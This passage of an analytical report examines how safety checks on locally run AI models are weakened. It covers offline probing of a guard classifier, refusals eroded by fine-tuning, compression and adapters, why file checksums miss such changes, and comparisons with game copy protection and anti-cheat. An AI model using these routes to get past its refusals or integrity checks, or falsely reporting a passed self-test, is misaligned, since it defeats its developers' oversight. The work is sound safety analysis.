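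However, MobileGrail restrains its owner in some cases. Its safety policy counts sending a sexually harassing message as unsafe even if the user explicitly asks for it. The same guard can therefore have a low m for fraud against the owner and a much higher m for harassment by the owner, and a single benchmark score won't show the difference.

### Why a readable copy weakens the guard on other devices

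The calculation so far treats r as fixed, but r can also fall on unmodified phones if one person can read and run a copy of the guard.

Someone who tests prompts on a cloud service risks losing their account. With a copy of the guard on their own machine, they can test as many as they like without anyone else knowing. At LiteLMGuard's speed of 135 milliseconds per prompt, a phone could check 10,000 prompts in under 23 minutes. They can also see how close each attempt came to passing, because a classifier normally computes a score and compares it with a threshold.

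Suppose the guard has a 95% chance of catching any given wording of a harmful request, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 50 wordings gets past it is then 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The real chance would be lower because wordings of the same request resemble each other, but someone with a private copy of the guard can try more than 50.

Once someone with access to the guard model finds a wording that gets past it, they can post it online. The wording will work on every other phone with the same guard, and the people who use it don't need root access or technical skill. One person's model-level access therefore gives everyone else an input-level attack. Agyemang and colleagues found readable weights in 368 of the 1,137 Apple model files they collected, and many files were identical across devices, so a flaw in one copy is also present in the others.

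In the earlier example, if this reduced r from 0.95 to 0.70, the guard would block 0.70 × 0.4, or 28%, of harmful requests, down from 38%. The whole drop would come from owners who had not modified their phones.

Keeping the weights secret offers limited protection, because developers often build on public models. Huang and colleagues describe a test in which researchers misled the models in 38 of 53 Android apps by studying similar public models. Publishing a guard also has advantages. Nakka and colleagues released their code and training data, so other researchers can look for mistakes and improve the guard.

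A developer can also retrain the guard on the wordings that got through and send out an update, which raises r again on devices that install it. The update doesn't reduce m, because owners who removed the old guard have no reason to install the new one, and anyone who could read the old copy can probably read the new one.

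## What happens to refusals that are trained into a local model?

A trained refusal is one of the answers the main model can give. A guard model instead produces a separate verdict, which an owner can ignore by changing the code around it. Changing the main model's weights can remove the trained refusal, even if no one intended to.

### How training produces a refusal

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses its weights and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. In refusal training, developers pair harmful requests with answers that decline them, and adjust the weights in small steps until the model is likely to decline such requests.

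If someone asks Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for instructions on robbing a bank, it answers that it can't fulfil the request. Its weights file contains about 8 billion numbers that together make this answer more likely than a plan for the robbery, with no separate list of forbidden topics. The same numbers determine how the model summarises an email or solves an equation, so training it to do either task better can change what it refuses.

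Whoever can change the weights, or choose which model the app loads, decides whether the model refuses. That may be the phone's maker, the app's developer or the device's owner.

### How common are models with their refusals removed?

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of making it. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately weakened or removed the refusals, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Producers published about 89 originals a month until a free tool automated the work in late 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

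The copies make these models hard to withdraw. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so removing those accounts would affect a large share of the supply. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of the three, which had published 936 copies, but 10a Labs reports that copies of that account's models remain available elsewhere.

These figures count entries on the site, so the number of distinct models is lower. An AI classifier sorted the entries, and nobody checked its accuracy against human labels. The search also missed private collections and other hosting sites.

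An earlier count was broader because it included any model that doesn't refuse, whether or not someone had altered it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced which models people had built from a small set of known uncensored models and datasets. They identified 11,598 uncensored models, and all 84 that they tested from a random sample were uncensored. Twenty-five of the 11,598 had more than a million downloads each. The most popular, with over 19 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that never had safety training.

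Downloads are also a poor measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use open models, warns that bots and automated software tests inflate download counts, particularly for small models. But a company can download a model once and run it for thousands of people.

Uncensored models usually answer harmful requests in tests. According to 10a Labs, Bahrad Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 of these models in 2025 and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. One model that Lin and colleagues tested answered 92.7%. Sokhansanj also found, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), that more than half of the uncensored models came in a file format designed for consumer hardware.

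The radio station WYSU (2026) reported that members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of such models in late April. The station noted that people can download the software from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are public websites, although one member described it as available on "kind of the black market".

### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. People do it to make a model better at a task or more like its user, and it can weaken refusals even if every example is harmless.

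*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent experiment. The researchers made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five public datasets with no harmful content. Three contained general instructions and answers, including one about programming, and the other two contained school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Each training run used 1,600 examples.

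The share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. The table gives results for the five smallest models, each of which Cao and colleagues fine-tuned 15 times with adapters.

| Model | Complied before | Versions up by 10 points or more | Complied after, in those versions | Complied after, in the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
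| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18.1–23.6% | 1.7–15.3% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 11.8–47.6% | 0.3–8.3% |

How much training weakened refusals depended heavily on the type of data. General instructions usually weakened them, while mathematics and medical questions mostly did not. Llama-3.1-8B began to list the steps of a bank robbery after training on the most damaging general dataset, but it still refused after training on the mathematics problems. OLMo-2-13B was the exception, because the mathematics problems raised its compliance by 23 to 35 points. Repeating a run with the same model and data but a different random seed could also change the result by up to 26 points.

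The fine-tuned models with weakened refusals still carried the information that a request was harmful, but it had less effect on their answers. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal state, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the classifier was right for at least 97.7% of requests in every version. But at the last step before the answer begins, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar view through mathematical analysis, and argues that it explains both why refusals are so fragile and why they can be restored.

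In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, the weakening also began early. After 200 examples, compliance had already risen by 9 of the eventual 22 points.

It is now feasible to fine-tune a local model on a phone using its owner's data. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, trained personal adapters for a model with 3 billion parameters on an iPhone 17 Pro. Training on a history of 405 product reviews, in 1,215 steps of one example each, took 1.74 hours and used 47% of a battery charge.

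That is about as many examples as Cao and colleagues used, but the phone's refusals might not weaken as much. Geyko and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, 20 times lower. Their adapters also learned narrow tasks, such as predicting a star rating, and narrow tasks did little damage in most of the larger models. But an assistant that learns to draft its owner's messages would train on something closer to general instructions and answers. Geyko and colleagues measured how well the adapters personalised the model, not whether it still refused, so the risk that real personal data would weaken a phone-sized model's refusals is plausible but unmeasured here.

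Safety scores for fine-tuned models are unreliable when the models answer harmful questions with incoherent text. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of this. Cao and colleagues avoided the problem by labelling incoherent answers separately.

### Does compression weaken refusals?

A developer may test a model at full precision, while its users run a 4-bit copy, in which each weight is rounded to one of 16 values. The copy takes up about a quarter of the space, and someone other than the developer often makes it.

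Compressed copies of a model can lose most of their refusals while still writing well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and format, using models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of them, refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while text quality held up. Two popular 4-bit methods reduced the refusals of Llama-3.2-1B by 62 and 68 points, even though its quality score rose. Someone who checked only the quality of these copies would have approved them. Milder compression had little effect on refusals. In one 5-bit format, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points.

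But compression can also make a model refuse more. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B prompts designed to get around its refusals. The original complied with 45.0% of them, and a 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was not better at recognising harm. In a different stress test, the rate of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-3B rose from 18.0% to 24.2% after compression. A third model showed no clear change in either test.

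Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. When he shuffled the rounding errors among the weights, the average effect was close to zero. When he reversed the sign of every error, the shift in refusals reversed too. The result therefore depends on how a method rounds the weights, and knowing that a copy uses 4 bits isn't enough to predict it. This may be why Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 to 23 points less often after two other 4-bit methods, although he and Kaya also used different prompts.

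Larger models may tolerate compression better. In *MOMAT* (2026), compression raised the success rate of harmful requests by 3 to 4 points in a model with 7 billion parameters and lowered it slightly in one with 13 billion, but this comparison covers only two models. The safest approach for a phone maker is to compare each compressed copy with its original, as Kaya recommends.

### Why an intact model file is not enough

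A developer might try to protect refusals by checking the model's file with a checksum, a short number that software computes from the file. Changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the checksum, so a match indicates that the file is the one the developer released.

It doesn't follow that the model behaves as released, and adapters are the clearest example. A language model repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers x by large tables of weights. For one such table W, the original model computes Wx. With a common type of adapter, the device computes this instead:

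Wx + BAx

The adapter's weights are held in two tables, B and A, which are much smaller than W, the table of the model's own weights. Applying the adapter has the same effect as replacing W with W + BA, but the file containing W doesn't change. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such adapter for a model with 1.7 billion parameters has 17.4 million parameters and takes up 35 megabytes, about 1% of the model's size.

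An adapter of this type is enough to change what a model refuses. Cao and colleagues made 120 of their 138 model versions with such adapters, and 66 of those 120 had weakened refusals. If the adapter was stored in its own file, a checksum of the base model would still have matched in all 66 cases.

Text that an app adds to a request can also affect a model's answers, without changing its weights. Some assistants store memories about their user and include them in the prompt. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how memories of a person's emotional state or circumstances can make a harmful request seem more justified, so the model complies. A developer's system prompt, the instructions placed before every request, can also shift the answers.

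The runtime, the software that loads the weights and does the computation, can also be altered so that it reads the correct file but computes something else. Kaya found that even an ordinary setting, choosing words with some randomness instead of always taking the most likely one, changed which prompts got a harmful answer.

A complete check would have to cover all of these:

- the base weights, both in storage and in memory, since Huang and colleagues point out that protection has to follow a model through every form in which the device stores, loads or converts it
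- every adapter, and how strongly the runtime applies it
- the files that turn text into tokens and mark where the user's request ends
- the system prompt, stored memories and any other text added to the request
- the runtime and its settings
- the app's code, including the part that chooses which model answers
- the operating system and the checking program itself, because either could report a false result

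The check would also have to continue while the model runs, or someone could load a different adapter right after the check finished. Proving all this to a remote server is another problem.

Better engineering of the check won't solve the problem of personal adapters. A phone maker can publish a checksum for an adapter it made, but an adapter trained on one person's messages exists on only one phone, so there is no approved copy to compare it with. Geyko and colleagues note that phone makers currently ship identical weights to every user, which means one set of tests can apply to every copy. Once each phone has its own adapter, someone would have to test whether each combination of model and adapter still refuses.

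### What the developer can see

*LOCAL* (2026), a study of AI agents that learn on the device, lists a user's corrections, repeated preferences, abandoned plans and follow-up questions as possible training data. Keeping this data private is a main reason to train on the device. The developer knows which base model it shipped and what training program it wrote, but it doesn't see the training examples or the finished adapter. It won't learn that refusals have weakened unless the device tests for that and reports the result. With open models, the developer may not even know who is running them.

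Updates add to the uncertainty because a developer can test a new base model before release, but not with every user's adapter. When Chen and colleagues moved personal adapters unchanged onto a revised version of the same model, accuracy on a film-tagging task fell by 7.2 points, and 23% of the answers that had been right became wrong. Their system avoids most of this by training a new adapter to imitate the old personalised model. They didn't study refusals, but if the old model had stopped refusing some requests, an adapter trained to imitate its free-text answers might reproduce that fault.

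In federated learning, the developer sees a little more. Each device trains on its own data and sends only the changes in its weights to a server, which combines them into a shared model. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a server working with combined changes can't identify the harmful examples behind them. In the paper's simulation, ten devices trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on data that was about 40% harmful. An automated attack then succeeded against the shared model 77% of the time. The result shows how much damage harmful data can do when the developer never sees it, though it is little evidence about the effect of harmless personal data. The paper's remedy also relies on a local check, a small classifier on each device that replaces harmful examples with refusals before training.

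A simpler precaution would be to test the model after each round of learning. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula and colleagues (2026) repeatedly adapted small models and compared their outputs on a fixed reference set. This revealed harmful changes that did not show up in scores on the users' own tasks. A phone could do the same with a fixed set of harmful requests, discard any adapter that weakened refusals, and send the developer only a pass or a fail, with no personal data. This seems well worth doing for owners who want the check to work, but an owner who wants the refusals gone can skip the test or falsely report a pass.

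### Does it matter if a small model stops refusing?

Someone could object that removing the refusals from one more small model gives a criminal nothing new if thousands of models without refusals are free to download.

There is good evidence that people deliberately remove refusals from models small enough to run locally. 10a Labs found that 41% of the entries it collected were for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop. Some ordinary models hardly need altering. Nakka and colleagues, for example, found that three small models answered most requests that were plainly harmful. A phone maker that made its small model's refusals very hard to remove would therefore probably send determined users to another model and prevent little harm.

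But the objection assumes that people will use whatever is available. 10a Labs also found that new GitHub applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the supply of models increased sharply, and it coincided with the growth of a service that made them easy to install. If convenience matters this much, a model that is already on the phone could reach people who would never look for one on Hugging Face. But a modified phone model still takes some effort to set up, so this is a reason to watch for tools that make setup easy rather than evidence that they would cause harm.

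The compliance rates don't measure how much a modified local model would add, because a model can comply with a request and still give a wrong or useless answer. Measuring that requires comparing what people can accomplish with the modified model to what they can accomplish with the best free alternative that runs on the same device. For example, if a phone maker shipped a model that was much better at finding flaws in software than anything people could download, its refusals would matter far more than those of a model that mostly summarises messages.

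The objection that thousands of uncensored models already exist is weakest when a model loses its refusals by accident. A teenager who asks a personalised assistant about self-harm hasn't gone looking for one of those models, and their existence doesn't make the assistant's answer safer.

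## What has copy protection for games shown?

Game publishers have spent decades trying to stop customers from removing copy protection from games on their own computers. Unlike AI developers, publishers can roughly measure what each week of protection is worth, because a game usually sells fewer copies once people can get it for free.

Copy protection is a form of digital rights management (DRM), technology that limits what customers can do with their copy of a work. Most DRM uses client-side enforcement, meaning that software or a device in the customer's possession applies those limits.

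### From DVDs to PC games

The film industry tried client-side enforcement on a large scale with the DVD. From 1996, studios encrypted films with the Content Scramble System (CSS), and only manufacturers who signed a licence got the keys. The licence required players to block copying and reject discs sold for other parts of the world. Every player could decrypt films, so the rules held only if every player enforced them, as with digital audio tape.

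In October 1999, about three years after the first DVD players went on sale, a free program called DeCSS appeared online that let people copy films from DVDs to their computers. The studios couldn't simply switch to a stronger system, because existing players could not have played the new discs.

The studios went to court instead. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998, forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools for doing so. In 2000, a federal court in New York ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop offering DeCSS, but copies stayed online elsewhere. In 2009, a court in California stopped the company RealNetworks from selling RealDVD, a program for copying DVDs to a hard drive. The law could stop an identifiable company, but it didn't get rid of the free programs, which had been copying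 DVDs for ten years by then.

*Giant Pink Scorpions*, Moshirnia's law review article about game piracy, says that neither DRM nor lawsuits against downloaders and websites brought music and film piracy under control. But DVD sales kept growing for years after DeCSS defeated the studios' copy protection, perhaps because most people found it easier to buy or rent a disc than to copy one.

### What Denuvo does and what it promises

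Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto, makes the leading anti-tamper software for PC games. Anti-tamper software hides how a program works or detects changes to it, which makes the program slow and expensive to modify.

An online store such as Valve's Steam has its own DRM, which checks whether a player has bought the game. Denuvo's software makes that check hard to remove.

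Denuvo also ties the game to the player's computer. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* describes a one-time activation when the player first starts the game, which lasts until the computer's hardware or software changes. Until then, the game can run without contacting Denuvo again, so the protection depends on code on the player's own computer.

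Irdeto's case to publishers is mainly about the period just after release. DSOGaming reports figures from an Irdeto press release about a major sports game without anti-tamper protection, which pirates cracked on release day. Irdeto counted 355,664 illegal downloads in two weeks, 12% of them on the first day, and put the potential loss at $21,336,283. That is $59.99 per download, so Irdeto treated every download as a lost sale at full price. Many of those people would never have paid that much, so the true loss from these downloads was probably much smaller.

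For years, Denuvo delayed piracy as publishers wanted. McNally (2026), in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, recalls that it was long the only way to keep a big new game off private piracy sites in the first minutes after release. Its protection usually lasted at least 12 weeks, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, which describes the main independent study of Denuvo's value.

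### What a few weeks of protection are worth

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, published that study in the journal *Entertainment Computing*. He looked at 86 games with Denuvo that came out on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

Publishers rarely release sales figures, so Volckmann estimated how sales changed after a crack from the number of new Steam user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players. To separate the effect of the crack from the usual decline in sales as a game ages, he treated the timing of cracks as random, according to TechSpot. If luck determines which games pirates crack early, the games they haven't cracked yet show roughly how the cracked games would have sold without a crack.

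WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives his estimates by the week of the first crack. The table applies them to a game that would earn $50 million if nobody cracked it.

| First crack appears | Share of total revenue lost | Loss on a $50 million game |
|---|---|---|
| In the release week | about 20% | $10 million |
| Six weeks after release | about 5% | $2.5 million |
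| Twelve weeks after release | close to zero | close to zero |

Delaying the crack from the release week to week six is therefore worth $7.5 million to this publisher. Another six weeks of delay adds only $2.5 million, and protection after that adds almost nothing.

The loss shrinks because a crack can only reduce sales that haven't happened yet. KitGuru reports that a crack cut revenue by about 19% in each week that followed. If that percentage stays the same over time, then:

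share of total revenue lost = 0.19 × share of revenue still to come

In the release week, nearly all the revenue is still to come, so the loss is about 19%, close to Volckmann's 20%. A 5% loss at week six means that the game has already earned roughly three quarters of its revenue, with about 26% (0.05 / 0.19) still to come.

Publishers have to choose a protection before they know how long it will last. Suppose the publisher of the $50 million game expects a 20% chance of a crack in the release week, a 30% chance of one at week six, and a 50% chance that the protection lasts at least 12 weeks. The expected loss is 0.2 × $10 million + 0.3 × $2.5 million, or $2.75 million. If an unprotected game would lose the full $10 million, Denuvo is worth $7.25 million to this publisher, minus its fee and any sales lost to players who refuse to buy games that use it.

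Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes Volckmann's conclusion that there is "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term". He put the limit at three months. Some publishers already remove it early. TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* reports that the game lost its protection in July 2026, two months after launch. But KitGuru notes that most publishers who remove Denuvo wait about a year.

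### How reliable are the estimates?

The general pattern is believable, because most games sell best when they are new. The exact percentages are less certain.

Reviews and player counts are indirect measures of sales. Steam reviews are a reasonable choice because people normally need the game in their Steam library to post one. But if a crack changes how willing buyers are to write reviews, the estimate will be wrong even if sales stay the same. The data also exclude a publisher's revenue from other stores.

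The timing of cracks may not be random either. Volckmann found no feature of a game that predicted a quick crack, and heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* mentions price and user ratings as examples. This supports his assumption that the timing is random, but crackers may choose games for reasons that don't appear in the data. If they prefer games that people are especially excited about, and interest in those games fades unusually fast, piracy didn't cause some of the apparent loss.

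All 86 games had Denuvo, so the study compares protection that failed early with protection that lasted, rather than directly comparing protected games with unprotected ones. Players who avoid Denuvo because they believe it slows games down would have skipped games in both groups, so the study can't measure sales lost because of the protection itself. If Denuvo usually lasted 12 weeks, only a minority of the games can have provided direct evidence about early cracks, so the release-week estimate, which matters most to publishers, may rest on relatively few games.

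News reports also differ on what Volckmann's average means. TechSpot says that Denuvo protected about 15% of total revenue. Heise online calls the 15% the average fall in revenue during the first 12 weeks and also gives a median of 20%. Someone using these numbers to decide whether to buy Denuvo should probably treat 20% as a rough figure for the revenue lost to an early crack, and expect a smaller loss on average.

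### The bypasses of 2025 and 2026

Volckmann's data end in 2022. In late 2025, pirates produced a new kind of bypass that left Denuvo in the game but made it ineffective. A crack removes the protection from one game, and the cracker has to repeat much of the work for the next. Pirates could adapt the bypass to new games much faster.

In early 2026, bypasses made protected games available to pirates on the day of release. By late April, pirates reported that they had cracked or bypassed every single-player game with Denuvo, except virtual-reality games.

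People who used the early bypasses had to turn off several Windows security features and give software from anonymous pirates deep access to their computers. Later versions required fewer changes, but VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that some players still didn't want to take the risk, so traditional cracks remained popular. One cracker released five on a single day in September.

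In the example of the $50 million game, Denuvo was worth $7.25 million because the publisher expected it to last at least 12 weeks half the time. If a bypass is certain to appear on release day and every pirate is willing to use it, the expected loss is $10 million with or without Denuvo, so the protection is worth nothing. Denuvo would still be worth something if no ordinary crack appeared and some pirates avoided the bypass, but only because they were afraid of damaging their computers. If half of the potential pirates avoided it, the loss would be about $5 million, and Denuvo would save the publisher about $5 million.

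A publisher who relied on Denuvo's earlier record would have expected weeks of protection in 2026. The many games in that record were not independent evidence, because they all used versions of the same product. One new technique could therefore defeat the protection on almost all of them within months. Local AI checks have the same weakness if many phone models run them in the same way.

### The repair was a request to a server

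Denuvo and the publisher 2K Games reportedly responded by adding a recurring online check to several games, including *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. At least once every 14 days, the game has to get a valid reply from Denuvo's servers. Tom's Hardware reports that the bypass can't imitate this reply, because it comes from a computer the player doesn't control.

This makes piracy harder, but the game is still on the player's computer. Someone who fully cracks it can remove the code that requests the reply, so the game runs without one. The online check therefore defeats the easier method, which works on many games, and forces pirates to go back to cracking each game separately. The check would be much stronger if the server also provided something the game can't run without.

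The check can also stop paying customers from playing games they bought. This may happen to someone who travels or has a poor connection, or to everyone if Denuvo's servers fail. A similar check on a local AI model would prevent the model from running offline for long periods.

### What the lawsuit changed

On 14 September 2026, Denuvo sued an anonymous cracker known as voices38 in a federal court in California for cracking 26 games, including *Hogwarts Legacy* and *Resident Evil Requiem*. Van der Sar writes in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that this appears to be the first time Denuvo has sued a cracker in a US court. The list of games was already out of date, because voices38 had released more cracks in the preceding weeks.

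Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of these games, so it can't sue for copyright infringement. But the DMCA allows anyone harmed by a violation of section 1201 to sue, and Denuvo argues that the cracks harm its business of selling protection. It is asking for damages and an order barring voices38 from circumventing its software in any game, including future ones.

The first visible effect was on another group, DenuvOwO, which had released bypasses for more than 60 games and reportedly disbanded within two weeks because of the lawsuit. *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) also relays a forum user's guess that others could easily continue the group's work, because its releases may contain the source code. A third group, RUNE, had also learned to defeat Denuvo in some games.

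The lawsuit had less effect on voices38, the person it was about, who wrote on Reddit, "Everything will continue as normal." Denuvo then tried to identify voices38, first making 46 requests for data from Discord, Reddit and Valve. The judge objected to the possible invasion of privacy, but on 16 October he approved a narrower set of nine. By the time *Denuvo gegen Voices38* (Frank, 2026) reported the decision, voices38 had announced two more cracks.

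The nine requests did not identify anyone. *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that Reddit refused to provide information and that the data from Valve and Discord did not help. Someone had deleted one of the Steam accounts on the day the court approved the requests. In late November, Denuvo asked for an extension until 15 March. It now wants to look into email and internet providers, a private file-sharing site and cryptocurrency addresses, according to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*. New cracks have continued to appear.

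The lawsuit could still help Denuvo. If voices38 never appears in court, the judge may rule for Denuvo by default, which would make it easier to get accounts and download links taken down. So far, the threat of legal action has led one group to stop, but it has not stopped voices38, who seems confident of staying anonymous.

Section 1201 would probably help AI developers less, because it protects access to copyrighted works, and a refusal mainly limits what a model will do for someone who already has access to it. In 2004, a US appeals court rejected a Section 1201 claim by the printer maker Lexmark, whose printers ran a check meant to block other companies' toner cartridges. The court found that the check did not control access to the printer's program, because anyone who bought a printer could read that program.

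The owner of a laptop with an open model is in a similar position, and a licence like Gemma 4's explicitly allows users to change the weights. A company that ships its model encrypted inside an operating system would have a better argument, at least if the weights count as a copyrighted work.

### Does the value of a refusal fade in the same way?

An AI developer can use the publishers' argument for delay only if most of the harm that refusals prevent would also happen soon after release.

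There is a reasonable case that a safety check is useful even if it lasts only a few months. AI models age quickly, and a phone model's refusals matter less once people can download an equally capable model without them. Some dangers also shrink as defenders prepare, for example when developers fix software flaws. For such dangers, the first months after release are the worst, and a check that lasts through them prevents a good deal of harm.

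But many dangerous answers stay dangerous. Working instructions for a nerve agent would be as harmful in ten years as today. And if a refusal loses its value because everyone can download an equally dangerous model, the danger has spread to more people, and the original developer has at best postponed the harm.

The length of delay that a developer needs depends on how quickly the danger fades. Suppose the extra harm that people could do with an altered model falls by half every H weeks. A protection that lasts T weeks then prevents this share of the harm:

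1 − 0.5^(T/H)

If the danger halves every 8 weeks, 12 weeks of protection prevent about 65% of the harm. If it halves once a year, the same 12 weeks prevent only about 15%, and preventing 90% would take more than three years of protection. Nobody has measured this halving time, H, for a model small enough to run on a phone, and it is probably very different for software flaws than for poisons.

Delaying a crack benefits a game's publisher because some players who can't get a free copy in the first week will buy the game. A person who can't get a forbidden answer from the model on their phone may wait for a bypass or use another model, so the delay prevents harm only if they give up or the answer becomes less useful in the meantime.

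Publishers can also ignore a small number of people who crack a game for their own use, but a developer can't ignore even a few people who remove the safety checks from a model that could help someone kill many people. That developer would need to know how long the protection lasts against the first capable person who tries to break it. Denuvo's record mostly covers publicly released cracks, so we can't tell from it how many others broke the protection earlier without telling anyone.

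## What has anti-cheat software shown?

Online games are a more hopeful precedent for local AI checks than copy protection. A cracked game keeps working for as long as someone has the file, but a cheat for an online game may stop working at any time because the company that runs the game can update it or ban the cheater. However, much of what makes anti-cheat software effective happens outside the player's computer.

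### What the software does on a player's computer

Two kinds of cheat dominate competitive shooting games, according to *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the University of Birmingham. A wallhack shows opponents through walls, and an aimbot aims the player's gun. Both need information from the game's memory. The game has to keep opponents' positions there to draw them, so a program that can read the memory can reveal opponents before they come into view. The cheater is a man-at-the-end attacker, meaning one who controls the machine the game runs on.

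Anti-cheat software compares the game's files with the originals, looks for foreign code inside the running game, and scans the computer for known cheats. Like anti-tamper software, it also makes the game harder to study. Many anti-cheat programs also record the serial numbers of the computer's parts so that the company can ban the machine as well as the account.

Windows runs ordinary programs in user mode, where each has its own area of memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, has far fewer restrictions. Early anti-cheat programs ran in user mode, at the same level as the cheats. In the mid-2000s, their makers began moving them into the kernel, where they can inspect any program and stop it from opening the game's memory. Windows normally loads code into the kernel only if it has an approved signature, which is available to anti-cheat software but not to cheats.

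Cheat makers then found ways to run their own code in the kernel, so anti-cheat software now searches the kernel as well. Most anti-cheat programs start when the game does, so they may miss a cheat that loaded earlier. Vanguard, which protects Riot Games' shooter *Valorant*, starts with the computer and keeps running even when nobody is playing.

All of this works only if cheaters leave Windows more or less intact. Collins and colleagues think most do, because cheat sellers need a product that ordinary customers can install, and few customers would replace their operating system for it.

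### What Secure Boot and a TPM add

Checks run by software in the kernel aren't fully reliable if the computer loaded something else first. Secure Boot addresses this by letting a PC start only software whose signature its built-in firmware accepts. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a security chip or an equivalent function inside the processor, stores keys and records what the computer loaded as it started. Anti-cheat software can check these records for signs of tampering.

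Electronic Arts (EA) required PC players of *Battlefield 6* to turn on Secure Boot. During the public test before the game's release in October 2025, the share of players with it on rose from 62.5% to 92.5%. About a month after release, 1.5% of PC players still couldn't turn it on. In a post titled *Battlefield 6*, EA community manager EA_Leeuw says that Secure Boot "isn't a silver bullet" and that people can get around it. But doing so leaves signs that EA can look for, so the requirement can help catch cheaters even when it fails to stop them.

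### What the server does

In most online shooters, the company's server keeps the official record of every player's position, health and ammunition, and each player's computer only sends it that player's actions. Someone who changes their health from 10 to 100 in their own computer's memory gains nothing, because the server still has it as 10.

The server still has to send an opponent's position slightly before that opponent comes into view, or the opponent would appear too late. A wallhack uses this information. An aimbot is also hard for the server to detect, because it sends actions that a very good player might send.

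Companies therefore look for suspicious patterns in how people play. EA's report *Battlefield 6* (2026) describes machine-learning models for detecting automated accounts, players who sabotage their own team and opponents who secretly cooperate. Reports from other players also help, but they are unreliable. EA found one account that had reported virtually every player in every match, and EA doesn't ban anyone based on player reports alone.

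Cheaters have usually spoiled some matches by the time they are banned. EA sometimes delays bans deliberately and issues many at once, so that cheat makers can't easily work out which detection method caught their customers. In June 2026, EA said it had begun to ban some flagged players immediately, for example when enough people report them, instead of leaving them in the game until the next wave of bans.

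### What strong defences do to the price of a cheat

Collins and colleagues studied 80 websites that sell cheats, mostly based in Europe and North America. The sites are well run and take credit cards, and many publish customer reviews and a list of which cheats currently work. Cheats for the games in the study cost between $10 and $240 a month.

The researchers estimated each site's customers by multiplying its monthly visits by the share of visitors who buy something from a typical online shop, which they put at 0.7% to 4%. They then multiplied by the site's average monthly price to estimate its income. Across all the sites, this gave 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the share of visitors who buy. Payment records from a court case showed that one seller had sold 5,848 cheats for the game *Destiny 2* in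 19 months. The researchers' method would have given at most 3,699, so their estimates may be low.

The researchers then tested the defences of 11 popular shooters. In each of 14 tests, they tried something a cheat might need to do, such as altering the game's files, and recorded whether the software blocked the attempt, crashed the game, banned the player or did nothing. They ranked the games by the results and converted the ranks to scores between 0.1 and 0.9. *Valorant* came first and *Fortnite* second. *Battlefield 1*, which relies almost entirely on its server for defence, came last. Running anti-cheat software in the kernel helped, but *Overwatch 2*, which doesn't do this, scored higher than two games that do.

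The average price of a cheat correlated very strongly with these scores (0.948, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation). A game's popularity had almost no correlation with the price (−0.101).

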